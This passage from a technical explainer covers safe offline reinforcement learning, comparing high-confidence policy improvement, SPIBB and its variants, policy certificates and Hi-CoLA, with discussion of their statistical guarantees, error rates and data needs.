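A policy very different from the behaviour policy may have a high estimated return but importance weights so variable that it will fail the test. For each policy it considers, the search therefore predicts the lower bound that a test set of the actual size would give. Among the policies with a predicted bound of at least B, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If there are none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound. Only this candidate is tested, so δ doesn't have to be divided among several policies.

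With few trajectories, the search tends to find policies that look certain to pass but then fail. To limit this, Thomas and colleagues also tried searching only among mixtures of the initial policy and another policy, using cross-validation to choose the proportions. If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, an equal mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

The test has an exact version, which uses the capped empirical Bernstein bound, and two approximate versions, which use the t-test and a bootstrap. Thomas and colleagues call the approximate versions "semi-safe". They argue that every version already assumes the environment stays the same after data collection. Where that is doubtful, as in advertising, the approximation error may be minor compared with the error from this assumption.

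On mountain car, with δ = 0.05 and the initial policy's estimated performance as the required level, the exact version found improvements with 900 trajectories, or 400 when the search used mixtures. With 50 trajectories, that version never changed the policy, but the bootstrap version could approve improvements with as few as 50. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions found an optimal policy.

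Thomas and colleagues also developed Daedalus, which collects new trajectories with the best policy approved so far and repeats the procedure as they arrive. Data collected with better policies are more relevant to further improvements. With 200 mountain-car trajectories, the approximate versions reached average returns of 0.70 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 from a single batch.

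However, every round is another chance to approve a bad policy. The paper bounds the probability of at least one such error in k rounds by 2δ, but adding up the error rates gives a bound of kδ. After 20 rounds at δ = 0.05, this bound is 1 and guarantees nothing, so an engineer who plans 20 rounds should use δ/20 in each. The variant in the experiments also reuses old test data that influenced later candidates, so even its exact test is only approximately valid after the first change of policy.

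### Bad policies that pass and good ones that fail

The error rate δ limits how often a bad policy passes, but not how often a good one fails. The table gives the chance of passing the warehouse test with B = 0.60 and 2,000 test attempts.

| True success rate | Chance of passing alone (δ = 0.05) | Chance of passing as one of five (δ = 0.01 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 5% | 1% |
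| 0.62 | 24% | 8% |
| 0.64 | 60% | 34% |
| 0.68 | 98% | 93% |

A policy with a success rate of 0.64 is an improvement, but the test rejects it 40% of the time. The last column also applies to a single policy if the engineer chooses δ = 0.01. Bad policies are then much less likely to pass, but the test rejects this good one about two-thirds of the time.

False approvals have been rare in practice. With δ set to allow a 5% error rate, Thomas and colleagues recorded none in their gridworld and advertising tests and a rate below 0.6% on mountain car. This is probably partly because many candidates were real improvements, and approving a real improvement is never an error.

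Radi (2022), in *A Framework for Safe Evaluation of Offline Learning*, measured how often approximate 95% lower bounds were too high on mountain car. The rates were about 5%, and slightly higher in two cases. Each rate came from 40 calculations, so 5% means that two bounds were too high. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing two or fewer would still be 22%.

Radi's tests also showed that a loose bound can lead to rejecting good policies. On mountain car and a pendulum task, several trained policies were better than the behaviour policy. Bounds from weighted importance sampling were never high enough to show this, but bounds from a learned model were. On mountain car, model-based and doubly robust bounds both showed an improvement by the fourth of ten training rounds.

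Radi uses new test data in each round, which keeps the candidate independent of the data used to test it. But the procedure allows an error probability of δ in every round, so its total error rate also grows with the number of rounds.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) compared several methods on 100,000 random data sets from a small gridworld. One method, RaMDP, penalises actions that are rare in the data. With a well-chosen penalty, its policies were among the best on average, but its safety test rejected every one. Some rejections were correct, because RaMDP occasionally produced very bad policies from small data sets. High-confidence policy improvement performed best with δ = 0.9, which permits errors nine times in ten, and was still close to safe. This suggests that its bounds were very loose on this task.

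### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues propose building caution into training instead. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the old policy. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

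The table shows one state with N = 10.

| Action | Times in the data | Estimated value | Old probability | Ordinary training | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 100 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 80 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Left | 8 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Down | 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Ordinary training produces a policy that always moves left, based on eight attempts that may have been lucky. SPIBB keeps the old probabilities for left and down and changes only the probability of going up, for which there is plenty of data. If no action reaches the threshold in any state, SPIBB returns the old policy, which has the same effect as returning "no solution found".

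The guarantee compares the new policy π with the old one, π_b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) ln( 2SA·2^S / δ ) ) − [ Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b) ]

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible magnitude of a return, and Ĵ is the expected return in a model estimated from the counts. The term in brackets is the improvement the model predicts. An earlier theorem required N visits to every state-action pair, whereas SPIBB requires them only where the new policy can differ from the old one. The engineer also needs a lower bound on J(π_b) to get an absolute lower bound on J(π).

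At practical values of N, the guarantee is vacuous. The gridworld in the experiments has 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. With N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is 181, while returns are at most 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million visits to each state-action pair where the policy may change.

The method worked far better than the theorem guarantees. The old policy's expected return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. With N = 20, even the worst 1% of runs were safe on average, and with large data sets the new policies were close to optimal. But these results come from one gridworld and are not a guarantee. In tests on random MDPs, SPIBB was the only method that remained safe when the old policy was already very good, but it was too cautious with small data sets when the old policy was bad.

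Later work reduced the data needed. *More for Less* (2023) derives smaller thresholds for the same permitted loss ζ. In a gridworld, its best variant needed about half as much data as SPIBB to begin improving on the old policy. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known relations between transition probabilities, so that data about one transition also help to estimate others. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes safe policy improvement as needing substantial data for each state-action pair.

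*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) introduced another variant, Soft-SPIBB, which allows small changes to the baseline policy where data are scarce, as long as the total estimated error in each state stays below a limit. It often found better policies than SPIBB. But Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) that the 2019 paper was wrong to call Soft-SPIBB provably safe. They developed corrected versions with a valid proof, but found that these too need huge amounts of data before their bounds become useful.

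SPIBB needs the old policy's action probabilities, which the engineer may have to estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) studies this case. SPIBB also needs a finite list of states. For a simulated helicopter with continuous states, Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a measure of how similar each state is to those in the data. On average, this neural-network version improved on the old policy, while ordinary training produced a worse one, but the theorem does not cover this version. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks that learn while they interact with the environment. It limits each update to policies close to the current one and relates the guarantee to the prediction errors of a learned model.

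### Certificates before every episode

A single test before deployment is not enough if the policy keeps learning afterwards, because its performance can drop sharply when it explores. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents algorithms that report, before each episode, a confidence interval for the current policy's expected return and an upper bound on how far that return is below the best possible. A person can then decide whether to let the policy run.

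Their algorithm for finite MDPs, ORLC, calculates both in four steps:

1. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from all earlier episodes.
2. Calculate an optimistic value for every action by adding a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, and choose the action with the highest value in each state.
3. Calculate a pessimistic value for the same policy by subtracting margins instead.
4. Report the interval between the two values at the starting state.

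Suppose the interval runs from 6.1 to 7.4. The policy's expected return is then at least 6.1, and no policy can do better than 7.4, so this policy is at most 1.3 below the optimum. If a clinic requires an expected return of at least 6.5, the lower bound of 6.1 is too low, so a doctor takes over for the next patient.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals are correct at the same time, so the user can check every one. The policy comes from the same data as its interval, which would invalidate an ordinary test. The proof avoids this problem by first bounding the best possible values, which do not depend on the data, and then bounding how far the current policy can fall short of them.

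An algorithm could satisfy this requirement by always reporting the widest possible interval. Dann and colleagues therefore also limit how often the intervals are wide. For episodes of H steps, the number of intervals wider than ε is at most on the order of

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

apart from logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, this is about 400,000 episodes before constants. The limit also assumes that the algorithm runs its own policy in each episode. If a person takes over whenever the interval is too wide, the algorithm may not get the data it needs to narrow it.

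A second algorithm handles environments that vary with observed information, such as a patient's background. When the mix of situations changed after two million episodes in a simulation, the policy's performance dropped and the certificates widened. The certificates had a correlation of 0.94 with the policy's true distance from the optimum.

The certificates also produced many false alarms. In another test, Dann and colleagues considered a rule that calls for intervention when the certificate exceeds 0.2. When it did, the policy was more than 0.2 from the optimum in just over 42% of cases, so more than half of the interventions would have been unnecessary. False alarms, like rejections of good policies, occur because the certificates have to remain valid in the worst case.

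### Training a network to predict the bound

*Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to maximise the lower bound instead of calculating the bound only at the end. It applies this to a bus service whose vehicles can leave the main route to collect passengers on request. The standard formula for the bound is slow to recalculate for each new policy. Capping also removes the gradient for trajectories with large weights, so the formula gives training little direction.

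Kang and colleagues therefore create many slightly altered copies of the behaviour policy and discard those that differ too much from it. They calculate a 90% lower bound for each remaining copy from the same logged trajectories. They then train a neural network to predict the bound from a policy's parameters, and train the policy by adjusting its parameters to raise the prediction.

In simulation, the new policy raised the average number of passengers per hour in the worst 5% of results to 63.52, from 57.07 with the original policy. The best of the three standard offline methods reached 61.95, and Daedalus reached 57.51. The new policy did almost as well (63.41) when the original policy left the route at random. The method also improved a policy in a detailed simulation of a Chicago bus route.

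These results show that the predicted bound is a useful training objective, but not that the final policy meets the 90% guarantee. The network can predict a higher bound than the formula would give, and training searches for policies with high predictions.

Recalculating the final bound with the formula would remove the network's error. The selection bias would remain because the same trajectories were also used to choose the policy, so the error rate could still exceed 10%.

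Kang and colleagues do not describe testing the final policy on separate data or report how often their bounds were false. The engineer could restore the guarantee by using some of the trajectories to train the network and the policy, then applying the formula once to the rest. The network's errors could not make this test invalid, because the network would only help to find a candidate policy. Some policies would fail the test, and such tests may partly explain Daedalus's smaller improvement.

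### Who sets the required level

Thomas and colleagues leave the required level and δ to the user. Steier proposes checking coverage first and collecting more data if it is poor, then deploying a policy only if its certificate shows that it is close enough to the optimum. This is his own recommendation, not an official standard. If even the best policy performs badly, the lower end of the return interval is a better basis for the decision than closeness to the optimum.

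Neither Thomas and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues cite an official or industry rule requiring a lower bound before deployment, although they write about advertising and public transport. Such a rule may still exist elsewhere.

If no rule sets δ, the engineer should choose it before seeing the test results. She can lower B afterwards without making the bound false, because L does not depend on B. But if she would accept a 95% bound whenever a policy fails at 99%, her test has an error rate of up to 5%, so she should report it as a 95% test even when the policy passes at 99%.
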